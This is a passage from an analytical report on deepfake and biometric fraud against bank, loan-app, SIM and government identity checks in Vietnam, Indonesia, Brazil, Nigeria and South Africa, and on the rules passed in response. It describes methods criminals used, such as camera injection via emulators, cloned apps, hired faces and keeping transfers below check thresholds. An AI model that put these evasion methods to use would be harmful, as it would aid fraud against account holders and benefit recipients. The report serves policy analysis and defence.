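The counts are also incomplete. In a single money-laundering case in 2025, police froze 1,000 accounts, more than the 682 that the central bank had counted nationwide the previous September. The gang was moving gambling money, so its accounts would probably never have entered the fraud statistics, because no fraud victim was complaining. The Ministry of Public Security separately counted 959 online fraud cases in the first half of 2026, with estimated losses of 1.5 trillion dong, according to VietNamNet (2026). That averages about 1.6 billion dong, or $60,000, per case, so police seem to be recording mainly large frauds.

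A better test would compare fraud on transfers just below and just above 10 million dong, before and after July 2024. If the face check works, fraud should have fallen more above that threshold than below it, and some may have moved below it. Banks have the data, but neither announcement included this breakdown.

### Two laundering cases, both called the first

In 2025, police in two northern provinces said they had found gangs using AI-made videos to pass the face check. In both cases, the videos showed the faces of the real account holders, whom the gangs had paid.

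Thai Binh police charged 21 people with gambling and money-laundering offences. VOV's *First AI-driven gambling ring worth over VND1 trillion busted in Vietnam* dates the police announcement of the case to 30 May. The gang allegedly laundered money for KUBET, a betting site with more than a million accounts. It hired people in Vietnam to open bank accounts, and a suspect in Taiwan operated them from computers. When a transfer was large enough to require a face check, the gang used an AI-generated video of the account holder, according to VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*.

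In the Ninh Binh case, the gang's leader allegedly paid locals to open accounts and submit 30-second videos of their faces, then used the videos to make AI versions of the faces. This let the group move money without the owners' knowledge, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M*.

| | Thai Binh | Ninh Binh |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 21 | 14 |
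| Alleged leader | A suspect in Taiwan, with a partner in Vietnam | Pham Hong Chuyen, 46, from Hanoi |
| Accounts frozen | Over 500 | 1,000 |
| Alleged sum laundered | Over 1 trillion dong, September 2024 to April 2025 | 1 trillion dong |

Reports of each case call it the first of its kind in Vietnam. The different police forces, leaders and numbers suggest two separate gangs. Both claims of being first probably come from police who had not seen the method before. The gangs could still have shared a client or supplier, since the sums and methods were similar.

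The national register would confirm these faces, so the gangs only had to get past the liveness check. With AI, they did not need hundreds of people on call to hold up a phone for a face check whenever they moved money.

The gangs could also have avoided the face check by keeping transfers small. Police say the Thai Binh group laundered over 200 billion dong a month, or roughly 6.7 billion a day. At 20 million per account per day, 333 accounts could move that much with codes alone, and police froze over 500. But launderers usually pass money through several accounts in a row, and every extra step would need another 333. The face check therefore made laundering more expensive, and the gangs evidently found AI videos cheaper than more accounts.

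Another gang that moved money for gambling sites in 2025 kept each transfer below 499 million dong to avoid banks' attention, VietNamNet reports. That is just under the threshold at which Decision 2345 requires a second test in addition to the face check, though the gang may have been trying to avoid other kinds of monitoring.

### The 2026 cases and the trade in accounts

On 26 June 2026, police in Thanh Hoa province charged eight people over a business that had allegedly collected and traded more than 1,000 bank accounts since September 2025. Người Lao Động's *Dùng phần mềm tinh vi vượt qua bảo mật sinh trắc học* (2026) reports profits in the billions of dong. *Bài 1* (2026), an article in the Ho Chi Minh City police newspaper Công an Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh, reports that the group sold and rented out accounts together with software for passing the face check, and that its customers used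 them for gambling, money laundering and illicit advertising.

The software carried out an injection attack, replacing the phone's camera picture with a portrait of the account holder already on the phone. The police newspaper ran the story in a series about AI as a criminal weapon, but the method it describes doesn't require an AI-generated face. If an ordinary portrait was enough, the affected banks' liveness checks were weak. OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam*, a machine-written entry in a public incident database, calls the software AI-enabled and says the gang accessed the accounts illegally. The newspaper once calls the phones' owners victims but mostly describes a trade in accounts.

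In March 2026, Hanoi police charged five people with making and selling tools that could get past some lenders' biometric checks. In July, Dân trí's *Nhóm tội phạm dùng AI tạo phần mềm "lách" sinh trắc học* (2026) reported on a Hanoi group that had bought source code abroad and used AI to adapt it and translate it into Vietnamese. Criminals used the devices the group sold to steal more than 14 billion dong (about $530,000). It is unclear whether this is the same group as in March. Using AI for programming makes it easier for people without much skill to produce such software.

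The supply of accounts seems large. Another Hanoi group collected, opened and traded more than 5,000 of them in a short time, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Bắt đối tượng 9X cầm đầu đường dây mua bán hơn 5.000* (2026). VnEconomy (2026) reports that a ring in Ho Chi Minh City, which began work in April 2026, paid Vietnamese citizens to register SIM cards in their own names and use them to open accounts with transaction limits of 1 to 3 billion dong.

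### Hired faces

Some gangs use real people instead of fakes to pass face checks. They recruit young people on low incomes, house them, and pay them a salary or a share of the profits from each account. The recruits stay on site and pass the live face check whenever an app requires it. The cybersecurity expert Ngo Minh Hieu describes the practice in SGGP's *Experts warn against careless personal data sharing in surge of bank frauds*, and says gangs use it for banks whose security defeats fake video. In mid-2025, police warned that some groups hold people captive and rent out their faces.

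A liveness check can't detect this method because the person, the card and the face are all genuine. Better deepfake detection may push more gangs towards it, although it costs them more. Hieu says students and poor workers sell a set of ID details and face videos for 500,000 to 1 million dong ($20 to $39), which is far cheaper than housing somebody for months.

Banks have a better chance of detecting such accounts by their behaviour. If forty strangers' accounts run from the same few phones and pass on every deposit within minutes, they look suspicious even when every face check succeeds. Vietnamese banks must record the device used for each transaction, so they have some of this evidence. The other approach is to punish account holders. In 2025 the central bank proposed fines of up to 200 million dong for renting out or lending an account, and the Ministry of Public Security proposed making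 it a crime. Such penalties may deter a student who wants quick money, but people held by gangs need to be rescued.

### Certified liveness checks

Under Decision 2345, the biometric should be hard to forge, but a certified liveness check was not required. The State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular No. 50/2024/TT-NHNN* (2024), which took over the decision's rules from January 2025, added that requirement. A face match must reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine users and accept fewer than 0.01 percent of impostors in a test with at least 10,000 samples. The system must also detect photos, videos and 3D masks, and a laboratory accredited by the FIDO Alliance must certify that it does.

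Banks had until 1 July 2026 to get the certificate, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Implementation of Circular No. 50/2024/TT-NHNN* (2024). Vietnam therefore relied on face checks for two years before it required proof that the checks could detect fakes, and both of the 2025 gangs operated during that period.

The circular requires banks to block the face check after at most ten failures, until they have identified the customer again. Ten tries still give an attacker a much better chance than one, so a bank that wants real protection should set a lower limit, though this would lock out more customers. If banks wrongly rejected 5 percent of checks, the maximum allowed, 2.2 million checks a day would produce around 110,000 wrongful rejections, most of which a second try should fix. The circular tells banks to offer customers with disabilities other methods, within the banks' "conditions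 and supply capacity".

Banks must also keep the biometric data from each customer's ten most recent face-checked transactions. Unlike an organisation that checks Aadhaar, a Vietnamese bank can therefore review the recording when a customer denies making a transfer. The stored face captures would also be useful to anyone who wanted to make deepfakes.

### Tampered phones, changed numbers and new companies

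The certificate covers fakes shown to a camera, but the Thanh Hoa software bypassed the camera. The central bank addressed this in a second set of rules, Circular 77/2025, in force since 1 March 2026. Its press release, *Thông cáo báo chí về việc ban hành Thông tư sửa đổi* (Ngân hàng Nhà nước Việt Nam, 2025), cites deepfakes, malware and "ghost" companies as the reasons. Banking apps must now shut down on a rooted phone, on an emulator, or when debugging tools are attached.

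The Thanh Hoa group allegedly kept trading until June, three months after the rule began. Some banks may have been slow to comply, or the software may have hidden the tampering from the apps. According to LuatVietnam, a legal information service, the rule also requires banks to review their app versions at least every three months and stops customers from going back to an older version, which may lack the new defences.

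Circular 77 also addresses the weakness that the Ahmedabad gang allegedly exploited in India. Under the 2024 circular, a single method, such as a one-time code, was enough to change a customer's details with the bank. Changing a phone number, email address or ID document now requires both a face check and a second test, such as a code or a secure digital signature, so a fake face alone should no longer be enough to redirect a customer's codes.

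The new rules on companies close a gap in Decision 2345, which did not require face checks on company transfers of any size. Gangs took advantage of this. Police in Hung Yen province prosecuted five people for setting up more than 100 corporate accounts and selling them to criminals based in Cambodia, Biometric Update reports. A new corporate customer now needs a biometric check or a secure digital signature for a transfer above 50 million dong, or once the day's total passes 100 million. VietNamNet's August report gives 1 July 2026 as the starting date and says the rule covers newly founded companies and accounts less than 12 months old. A gang could still buy an older company together with its account, or wait until a new account is a year old.

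The central bank has also tightened checks on new accounts. Customers who open one at a branch must meet staff face to face and pass a biometric check, under rules phased in up to March 2026 (State Bank of Vietnam, 2025). This should stop people who use somebody else's ID card, but someone hired to open an account in their own name can still pass.

### The shared list of suspect accounts

The central bank's SIMO system is better suited to detecting accounts that rely on hired faces, because it flags accounts for signs of wrongdoing regardless of whether the owner is genuine. Banks and payment companies pool records of suspicious accounts, cards and e-wallets, and customers get a warning before they send money to one of them. The list grew from about 350,000 accounts in mid-2025 to more than 688,000 records by August 2026, with 149 institutions connected.

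By 23 March 2026, SIMO had issued warnings in 3.5 million customer interactions, and users had cancelled or suspended more than 1.1 million transfers worth 3.99 trillion dong ($152 million). The average transfer was about 3.6 million dong, well below the 10 million at which a face check is required, so SIMO's list probably protects many payments that are too small for a face check. Some of the cancelled transfers may have been harmless, and some customers may have sent the money later by another route.

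The warnings also help victims who send the money themselves. Someone who believes a scammer's story will pass her own face check, and a message that the recipient is under suspicion may be the only thing that makes her stop. But an account goes on the list only after it attracts suspicion, and a gang that has bought thousands of accounts can switch to a new one.

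## Indonesia: face checks for SIM cards and online loans

Indonesian lenders offer loans through phone apps to people they never meet. In late August 2024, a large Indonesian financial institution reported deepfake fraud in its app and asked the security firm Group-IB to investigate. Group-IB, which did not name the client, found more than 1,100 attempts to use AI-altered photographs to pass the identity check for loans.

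### How the fakes got into the loan app

The lender's app looked for emulators, simulated phones and tampering, and required new customers to pass a face match and a liveness check.

The fraudsters got stolen ID cards through malware, social media and the dark web. They altered the cardholder's photograph, for instance by changing the clothes and hair, and submitted the result as a selfie. The changes presumably kept the selfie from looking like a copy of the card.

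Some fraudsters used an app that simulates an Android phone inside a real one. The loan app ran inside the simulation, which gave it a video file instead of the camera's picture. The fraudsters had to prepare a file of the right size and format, or the loan app would show a distorted picture or a black screen.

They also appear to have cloned the loan app, running several copies of it on one phone. Most fraud software treats each copy as a separate device. Group-IB traced the fraud to 45 devices, with about 24 attempts per device, but many of the Android devices had identical characteristics and were probably copies of the app on the same phone.

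The case is a warning for Vietnam, whose 2026 rules make banking apps shut down on emulators and tampered phones, because the Indonesian lender already had similar defences in 2024. Repeated use of the same devices was a better clue, and Group-IB recommends looking for it. It also suggests that lenders ask new borrowers to visit a branch for high-value loans, which would make those loans much less convenient.

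### How many fakes succeeded

Group-IB later recorded the 8,065 injection attempts on one institution's loan checks between January and August 2025. Biometric Update's report on them doesn't name the institution or its country. Each case involves loan applications at one Group-IB client, so the lender could be the same, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

If both counts come from the same lender, attempts rose from about 370 a month to about 1,000, assuming the earlier count covered the three months Group-IB used for its loss estimate. Closer monitoring after the first investigation could explain some of that rise. If the counts come from different lenders, perhaps in different countries, they don't show a trend, and their sum would not be an Indonesian total.

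Neither count shows how many fakes succeeded. Group-IB calls the 1,100 cases from 2024 "attempts" in one place and "fraudulent accounts" in another. It says the fraudsters got past the lender's defences, so some fakes worked, but it does not report how many loans the lender paid out. Even if every attempt had brought in $5,000, the average loan Group-IB assumes, the total would have been about $5.5 million.

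Group-IB's national estimate is much larger, at $138.5 million over three months. Group-IB applied this lender's fraud rate, about 0.05 percent of 2 million users, to the 166.2 million Indonesians of working age, which gives 83,100 frauds. At $5,000 each, those frauds would cost $415.5 million. The published figure is exactly a third of that, so Group-IB seems to have calculated a monthly average and labelled it as the three-month total. The method also treats every working-age Indonesian as a customer of an equally exposed lender. The $5,000 figure is high for an app loan, since it is roughly the country's yearly output per person.

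### What the financial regulator counts

Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) runs an anti-scam centre that takes complaints from the public. The centre received 1,379 reports of fraud that appeared to involve AI between its opening on 22 November 2024 and the end of June 2026, according to Saputra (2026), in *Per Juni 2026, IASC Terima 1.379 Laporan Penipuan Terindikasi Memanfaatkan AI*. Thirteen of these came in 2024 and the rest came later.

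Most of these reports seem to concern scams that deceived people rather than identity checks. The most common type is investment fraud, especially with deepfakes of well-known people, and Purnama (2026), in *OJK Terima 1.379 Aduan Kasus Penipuan Berbasis AI*, also puts deepfakes of public figures first. The OJK does not appear to have separately counted fakes that fooled an identity check, so the number could be anywhere from a handful to a few hundred. The OECD's *AI-Driven Financial Scams Surge in Indonesia, Over 1,300 Cases Reported* calls the reports "cases", although the OJK had said only that they showed signs of AI.

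The centre had received 636,014 fraud reports of all kinds by July 2026, so those involving AI made up about 0.2 percent. The total has since passed 700,000 (Wibowo, 2026, *Ada 700 Ribu Aduan Penipuan Sejak Akhir 2024*). In September the OJK's consumer protection chief, Dicky Kartikoyono, nonetheless listed deepfakes among the most common methods, along with shopping fraud, fake calls and false phone numbers (Saputra, 2026, *OJK Ungkap 1.379 Laporan Penipuan Pakai AI, Modus Makin Canggih*). Given the centre's figures, deepfakes can be common only if most victims fail to recognise them.

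Someone whose face a gang used to borrow money sees only a debt and has no way of knowing whether the gang used AI, whereas victims of a fake video of a minister can describe what they saw. The OJK's count is therefore a poor guide to fraud against identity checks, and Group-IB's covers only one or two companies.

### Regulation 7: a face for every new phone number

The government's main new face check is for SIM card registration. Scammers call and text from phone numbers, and lenders send one-time codes to them. Until 2026 a customer could register a SIM card by giving a national ID number and a family card number. Criminals often registered SIMs with other people's details, according to the government consultation described in Commsrisk's *Indonesia Begins National Facial Recognition Trial for SIM Registration*. Leaks of identity records have made these details easier to get.

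Under the communications ministry's Regulation 7 of 2026, shops sell prepaid SIM cards inactive. To activate one, the customer gives an ID number and has their face scanned at a phone company's outlet or in its app. The company encrypts the face data and sends it to Dukcapil, the civil registry, which compares it with the face on record, according to Jakarta Globe's *Indonesia to require biometrics for new phone numbers starting July* (2026). The number starts working once Dukcapil confirms the match. VOI's *Biometric Registration of SIM Cards Officially Valid* reports that the phone companies' association says the process takes less than five minutes.

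Phone companies may not keep the face data, a ban like the one on organisations that check Aadhaar in India.

Each person may hold up to three numbers with each phone company. Customers under 17 register with the identity and face of the head of their household. Companies must let people see which numbers are registered in their name and block any they don't recognise, according to Biometric Update's *Indonesia mandates biometric SIM registration*. This last rule may do as much good as the face check, because it can expose frauds from years ago.

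### What happened after 1 July

The ministry started with a trial in January 2026 that let customers choose between the face check and the old method. Customers registered 1.4 million numbers with their faces from January to April. In May a ministry official promised that the ministry would not relax the 1 July start date. Since 1 July every new prepaid number has needed a face check, according to CNN Indonesia's *Aturan dan Cara Registrasi Kartu SIM Pakai Verifikasi Wajah* (2026).

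Existing customers still did not have to register again as of 13 November. Biometric Update reported that they would have to, but a week after the rule started the ministry said that this was voluntary for the time being, according to Antara News' *Biometric SIM registration is voluntary for existing users* (2026). The check does apply to anyone replacing a SIM card, according to Nafian's *41,49 Juta Orang Sudah Registrasi Biometrik untuk Nomor HP* (2026).

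Face registrations rose from 8.79 million on 8 July to 41.49 million by October, or roughly 280,000 a day. The October total was more than double the ministry's year-end target of 18 million, but only 14 percent of the country's 297 million active numbers have gone through the check.

Within three weeks, the ministry had found SIM retailers using fraudulent methods to avoid the biometric registration procedure, according to Khalisha's *Biometric SIM registration hit 9.3 million as govt cracks down on misuse* (2026). Asmardika's *Perkuat Pengawasan Registrasi Biometrik, Komdigi Ingatkan Operator Pastikan Kepatuhan hingga Gerai* (2026) reported that on 23 July the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, summoned the heads of the phone companies and told them to make every shop and distributor follow the rules. At the same event she praised the companies for full compliance, according to Antara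 News' *Minister urges inclusivity in biometric SIM card registration drive* (2026). Both could be true, since a company can follow the rules in its own systems while a shop evades them.

In November the ministry described one such method, in which traders activate SIM cards with their own identity and sell them ready to use. Because the trader's face is genuine, the limit on numbers does more to prevent this than the face check. At nine numbers per person, a trader who wanted to sell 1,000 active SIMs would need about 112 people willing to register them with their own faces. Vietnamese gangs that rent account holders have shown that hiring such people is possible, but it costs far more than typing in stolen ID numbers.

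| Way to get a number that hides the user | Old method | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register with a stranger's ID and family card numbers | Enough | No longer enough |
| Buy a SIM that the seller activated in their own name | Possible | Still happens, but each seller can supply fewer |
| Buy a number that was active before July | Possible | Possible, because old numbers need no face check |
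| Register with a deepfake of the stranger's face | Unnecessary | Possible if the fake passes the liveness check |

### The case for the rule and the objection to it

Meutya justified the rule by citing Rp9.1 trillion (about $515 million) in reported digital fraud losses between November 2024 and early 2026. The real losses are probably higher, since she said more than 50 million Indonesian internet users had been victims, and only a small fraction of that number have complained to the anti-scam centre. Victims seldom get their money back. By July 2026 the OJK had blocked 604,923 bank accounts and secured Rp723.7 billion, according to CNN Indonesia's *OJK Amankan Rp723,7 M Dana Korban Scam, 604 Ribu Rekening Diblokir* (2026). That is at most 8 percent of the reported losses, which is a good reason to stop scams earlier.

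But the Rp9.1 trillion covers digital fraud in general, and the face check can reduce only the part that depends on an untraceable Indonesian number. The total doesn't show how large that part is. A fake investment advert on social media, for example, may not need such a number.

The trial doesn't show that face checks reduce fraud, either. *Indonesia to Require Biometric Verification for SIM Card Registration* (Nugraha, 2026) reports that the trial greatly reduced fraudulent registrations but gives no figure. But anyone with a stolen ID number could still choose the old method during the trial, so it is hard to see why the face check would have stopped them. A fairer test would compare scam complaints about numbers activated in June with complaints about those activated in July, when customers could no longer choose the old method.

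The main objection to the rule is that it subjects tens of millions more people to the kind of face check that fraudsters have already beaten at a lender. Niki Luhur, founder of the Indonesian identity company VIDA, says criminals now make fakes from ID card photographs and inject them directly into identity checks (Putra, 2026, *Penipuan Deepfake Makin Canggih, Wajah Foto KTP Bisa Ditirukan*). VIDA sells a product against such attacks, but his description fits what Group-IB found in 2024. A fake made from the victim's own ID photograph should also match the victim's face at Dukcapil, so the liveness check would have to stop it. The ministry says its system includes a liveness check (Santosa, 2026, *41,49 Juta Pelanggan Seluler Sudah Registrasi Biometrik*).

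Even an imperfect face check is still an improvement on the old method. If one in 1,000 new registrations came from an impostor with a fake face, 280,000 registrations a day would include 280 impostors. A check that missed 10 percent of the fakes would let about 28 of them get a phone number and stop about 250. Under the old method, all 280 would have needed only two numbers from somebody's documents.

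The objection is stronger for what happens afterwards. A lender may treat a face-checked phone number as good evidence that the borrower is genuine, when a fraudster could have used the same fake face to get both the number and the loan. Replacement SIMs carry a similar risk. The face check now required should stop most thieves from taking over a victim's number, but a thief with a good enough deepfake would then receive the codes sent to it. Lenders would be safer if they treated a recently replaced SIM as a reason for extra checks, even if its owner had passed a face scan.

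More checks also mean more chances to record people's faces. Luhur says fraudsters replay recordings of genuine identity checks. The ban on storage applies to the phone companies, but a dishonest reseller could use a second phone to film a customer turning their head for the app.

Ministry officials have found that some honest customers struggle with the face check, and some companies now provide private booths for women who wear hijabs. Phone companies support the rule but want lower fees (Khalisha, 2026, *Industry backs biometric SIM card registration, seeks lower fees*).

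Thailand began requiring a live face check for new SIM cards in August 2025, almost a year before Indonesia's became compulsory. It ordered all its mobile operators to use liveness detection, whereas published summaries of Indonesia's regulation focus on matching faces to the register. Thailand also makes phone companies share liability for scam losses if they neglect required safeguards, which gives them a reason to care whether the check works. Commsrisk, a trade publication on telecoms fraud, predicts that such rules will spread across East Asia and push scammers towards countries where SIM cards are still easy to get. It bases this on what SIM cards cost criminals, not on crime figures. If it is right, Indonesia could see fewer scam calls from Indonesian numbers and more from foreign ones, which its face check does not cover.

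## Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa: checking faces against government registers

Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa each let other organisations rely on government identity records, but in different ways. Brazil's federal government checks people itself and gives them a login with a trust level, which other services accept. Nigeria's identity commission asks the holder for consent, then answers lookups of the national number. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs sells lookups to companies at a fixed price and provides them free to public bodies.

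### Brazil: one login for thousands of services

Brazilians use a single account called gov.br, which has three levels, to access federal services. Serpro, the state IT company, describes how to reach each level, and a ministerial order, *Portaria nº 10.864, de 4 de dezembro de 2025* (Diário Oficial da União, 2025), sets the login rules.

| Level | How the holder reaches it | Login |
|---|---|---|
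| Bronze | The tax or social security agency confirms basic details | One factor, such as a password |
| Silver | A face match with the driving-licence photo, or confirmation by an accredited bank | More than one factor |
| Gold | A biometric match with electoral court records or the new CIN identity card, or a digital certificate | More than one factor |

A gold account gives access to all 4,500 services on the platform, including free electronic signatures. It also lets pensioners prove with a face scan that they are still alive, according to a help page from a federal university, UFPB (2022). Officials take the electoral court's photograph when voters update their registration, according to the same page.

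Because the reference pictures come from the state, the main threat at silver and gold is a deepfake of the real holder, which would match both the licence photo and the electoral photo. On the bank route to silver, an accredited bank that has already been tricked into opening an account in the victim's name may vouch for the fraudster to the government.

On 13 May 2025 Brazil's federal police launched Operation Face Off against a group accused of breaking into gov.br accounts by imitating their owners' faces. Officers served five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, according to Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no GOV.BR*. The security consultant Souza Júnior (2025) writes in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil* that the group reached about 3,000 accounts using deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks. That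 is an early figure from a police investigation, and it is not a count of deepfakes, because masks don't require AI.

Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) reports that the fake faces blinked, smiled and turned when the app asked them to, and that the group took benefit money and payroll loans through Meu INSS, the social security app. Lenders collect payroll loan repayments from the pension before the pensioner receives it, so the victim starts repaying automatically and no missed payment alerts the lender to the fraud.

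The December 2025 order came seven months later. It requires the platform to validate extra evidence before an account changes level and to keep checking that accounts still qualify for their level. It also makes a second login factor compulsory for silver and gold accounts. In 2022, UFPB described two-step login as optional. The new rule should stop a thief who has only the victim's face, unless a face scan alone can replace the second factor, which is how the Ahmedabad gang in India allegedly got around its victim's codes.

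Brazil requires benefit recipients with no biometrics on file to get a CIN, which, according to Folha do Progresso, also qualifies them for a gold gov.br account. The rule makes it much harder to claim benefits as somebody who doesn't exist. It does less to prevent account takeover, and may even make some people easier to impersonate remotely. Neither a person with no photograph in any government database nor a thief posing as them can pass a remote face check, but both can try once the state has a photograph.

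Brazil's government records remain scattered partly because two identity projects ran at the same time. The federal audit court, TCU, found that the electoral court's planned national document and the CIN duplicated each other, and ordered the responsible bodies to act.

Serpro also compares faces with driving-licence photos for other organisations through its Datavalid and Biovalid products. It told Congresso em Foco that it treats a similarity score above 93 percent as a very probable match. The score measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that the person is genuine. A good deepfake made from the victim's photographs could score higher than the victim would ten years after getting a licence.

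### Nigeria: lookups with the holder's consent

A Nigerian with a phone and a bank account normally has a number in the national register (NIN), a separate bank number (BVN) and a SIM card registered under the NIN. The three developed under separate rules. Chambers and Partners lists an act for the identity commission, regulations for phone subscribers and a central bank framework for the BVN. It also lists 2017 regulations that made the NIN mandatory for various purposes. Compulsory uses include SIM registration, passports, pensions and the university entrance examination, according to slides by Aziz (2023), then head of the commission.

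Phone numbers link bank accounts to the state register, because the SIM that receives a bank's codes is registered under the customer's NIN. A fraudster who uses somebody else's NIN to get a replacement SIM can therefore receive that person's codes without needing the BVN.

According to a presentation by Iwegbu, until 2025 companies checked NINs through software or an app for their agents, and paid for lookups with credits bought in advance. The holder usually took no part in the check. Aziz listed among the commission's difficulties that staff at service points allegedly reused people's personal information and linked SIMs to their NINs without their knowledge. An agent who has seen a customer's NIN can enter it again for someone else. Some websites were also reselling identity data.

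In May 2025 the commission responded with NINAuth, a set of web, software and phone services, and made it the only permitted route for NIN checks, according to Akintaro (2025) in *NIMC launches NIN authentication service for secure and seamless verification*. Holders must give explicit consent before a company receives data for a "know your customer" check, Nairametrics reports. The system also uses tokens, codes that stand in for the NIN so that a shop or agent need not see it.

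NINAuth handled 1.3 million requests a day when the register had 126.7 million people, according to *Nigeria’s digital identity architecture*, a sympathetic feature in The Guardian Nigeria. That is about one request per person every 97 days, so an unexpected consent request would be noticeable and a useful warning. Under the old system, according to the feature, people could not see who had looked them up.

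Consent protects people less well when they can't refuse. Someone buying a SIM will approve whatever the seller requests, and may hand over the phone so that the seller can do it. The app also needs a smartphone. A thief who set it up in a victim's name could approve his own requests, so the check at installation matters more than any later one. Consent also has no effect on the copies of people's details that companies and agents made before 2025.

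A country report published by the US Department of Justice cites 2018 press accounts that the office of Nigeria's National Security Adviser had a direct link to the SIM registration database. The 2011 SIM registration rules required phone companies to get a subscriber's written consent before sharing personal information, but exempted security agencies.

Making one platform compulsory also makes everybody depend on it. On 1 July 2025 Nairametrics reported that new SIM activations and SIM swaps had been disrupted nationwide while phone companies moved to the new system. *Direct all NIN-SIM issues to telecom operators, NIMC tells Nigerians* (Akintaro, 2025) reports that all of them had moved by the end of the month, and that the commission told customers with problems to contact their phone company. Interrupting SIM swaps is a security problem because someone whose phone has been stolen needs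 a replacement SIM to get the number back from the thief.

The consent requirement also covers only the NIN. Banks have a separate system, the BVN, under the central bank's rules, so a stronger NIN check may push fraudsters towards banks that rely on the BVN and have the weakest face checks.

### South Africa: ten rand a lookup

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs has let registered users check identities against the National Population Register since 2013. For most of that time, a real-time lookup cost companies R0.15. On 1 July 2025 the price rose 67-fold to R10 (about 55 US cents), though public bodies still pay nothing.

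The Department of Home Affairs explained why it raised the fee to R10 in *Home Affairs corrects unsustainable under-pricing of National Population Register verification service* (2025). The old fee didn't cover the cost of the service, so nobody had upgraded it. Companies sent far more queries than it could handle, more than half of the checks failed, and successful ones often took hours. Some users then profited from the breakdown by selling verification services at much higher prices. The department argued that the new fee was modest compared with what banks charge their own clients, and that it now offered a cheap alternative for checks that could wait.

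That alternative is a batch queue that runs outside peak hours. The Department of Home Affairs' *Fourteenth Amendment of the Regulations Made under the Identification Act, 1997* (2025) sets the price at R1 for each field a company asks about, whether or not an answer comes back. But the batch queue does not check biometrics, according to a summary by the credit bureau XDS, *Department of Home Affairs Update* (2025). A lender could pay R3 to confirm an ID number, a surname and a date of birth, while checking the face costs R10. The R3 check would catch an invented person but not an impostor with a real person's details.

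Marius Coetzee, who runs Ideco Biometrics, told TechCentral that small businesses would go back to certified photocopies of ID documents, and that lenders would build private systems to avoid the fee. He expected a lender to use its own system for a R1,000 payday loan and the register for a R500,000 loan.

Arithmetic supports him. If an impostor who gets through costs the lender the whole loan, a R10 face check on a R1,000 loan pays for itself only if it catches more than one impostor in every 100 applications. At the old price, one in about 6,700 was enough, and on a R500,000 loan one in 50,000 is enough even at R10. This calculation also leaves out the harm to the person whose name is on the loan, who may spend months clearing it. Small lenders will therefore check fewer faces than would be best for everybody, and higher fees will reduce checks further.

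The fee also affects some banks more than others. Coetzee said large banks had collected their customers' biometrics long ago and seldom needed the live service, whereas newer digital banks had to query it for each application. Capitec, a large bank, backed the upgrade and absorbed the extra cost. Larkin reports in *TymeBank slams ID verification fee hike as Cosatu praises reform* that TymeBank, a digital bank that offers a no-fee account to grant recipients and informal workers, called the increase "anti-poor" and "anti-competitive". It asked for a gradual rise tied to the service's performance and considered going to court. The trade union federation Cosatu supported the government because it saw the old price as a subsidy for financial firms, but said it would oppose any attempt to pass the fee on to customers.

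In the first week, the department reported that the police, the justice department and the grants agency were together running more than 180,000 checks a day, with answers in under a second and an error rate well below 1 percent (SAnews' *Home Affairs makes progress on identity verification service* (2025)). One company had moved over a million records to the batch queue. The department also let users who were slow to adapt pay for July to September based on their pattern of use in October. These are good results, but they don't resolve Coetzee's worry that companies would stop running checks. The department had also reported the low error rate before the fee took effect, so it seems to be due to the upgrade. The stronger argument for the fee is that it pays for upkeep and keeps the queue from filling up again.

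Even a R10 lookup does little good if a company's poor liveness check lets a deepfake through to the register. The Department of Home Affairs' draft rules of May 2026, *Amendment of Identification Regulations, 1998* (2026), would require a liveness check at every verification, to a standard the department sets. They would also allow only organisations legally required to check identities to use the register, and make them keep a log of their checks for at least seven years. Better checks will cost more, so small lenders would have even more reason to avoid them.

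The same draft creates a digital ID on the holder's phone. *South Africa unveils digital ID prototype, issues first credential* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the department showed a working prototype in October 2026 and plans to end the old green ID book in 2028. People would have to enrol in person, and the state would sign the credential cryptographically. In principle a company could check that signature without querying the register, which might save it the R10. To reduce the risk from a changed phone number, the draft lets the department suspend a digital ID while it re-verifies new contact details. Suspension is optional, however, and holders could report a new number through the app.

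### South Africa: face checks for grants

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) pays about 19 million grants, plus the smaller Social Relief of Distress grant, then R370 a month, to about 8 million people. In 2024 it introduced face checks for the relief grant, starting with people who wanted to change their phone number. SASSA texted recipients a link, and they took a photo of their face and sent it back, according to GroundUp's *Pilot programme rolled out to help recipients*. By July 2024 just over 100,000 people had passed the check.

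This put the check at a sensible point, since whoever controls the number can redirect the grant. But if a single photo was enough, a thief could have sent one from the victim's social media. The check also relied on the Home Affairs register, so SASSA couldn't send the link when that service was down. People with the green ID book were more likely to fail because its photographs are poorer, and SASSA told those who failed to get a new ID.

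From 1 September 2025 SASSA required biometric enrolment at its offices, by fingerprint or face, partly because its staff could not reliably spot forged green ID books (SAnews' *SASSA to introduce biometric enrolment in September* (2025)). Since March 2026 it has extended face checks from the relief grant to other grants, according to GroundUp's *New SASSA system piloted in Bellville office*. It has also introduced eLife Certification, in which recipients scan their faces to show they are alive. Families sometimes report a death late or never, and SASSA had kept paying grants to people who had died.

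eLife reverses the usual risk of a face check. A bank that wrongly rejects a customer's face loses some business, whereas SASSA may treat a recipient who doesn't complete the check as dead and delay or suspend the grant, according to SAnews' *SASSA beneficiaries urged to use e-Life Certification portal*. In April 2026 recipients across the country were reporting repeated failures of both the face check and the one-time codes, Francke (2026) found. The agency rejects the charge that it means to push out legitimate recipients and argues that it can't rely on old information indefinitely (SAnews' *SASSA steps up grant controls* (2026)).

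*Biometrics, verification curb social grant fraud* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the Treasury credits grant verification and administration with saving R13.1 billion, and wants to use similar methods for student bursaries and housing subsidies. Earlier in the year, SASSA had put the savings from better reviews at about R44 million a month. At that rate, reaching R13.1 billion would take almost 25 years, so the Treasury's figure probably covers several years and more kinds of control. Neither figure separates out the savings from face checks, since reviews also look at income and marital status. The savings could also include grants that stopped because someone failed a scan, not because of fraud.

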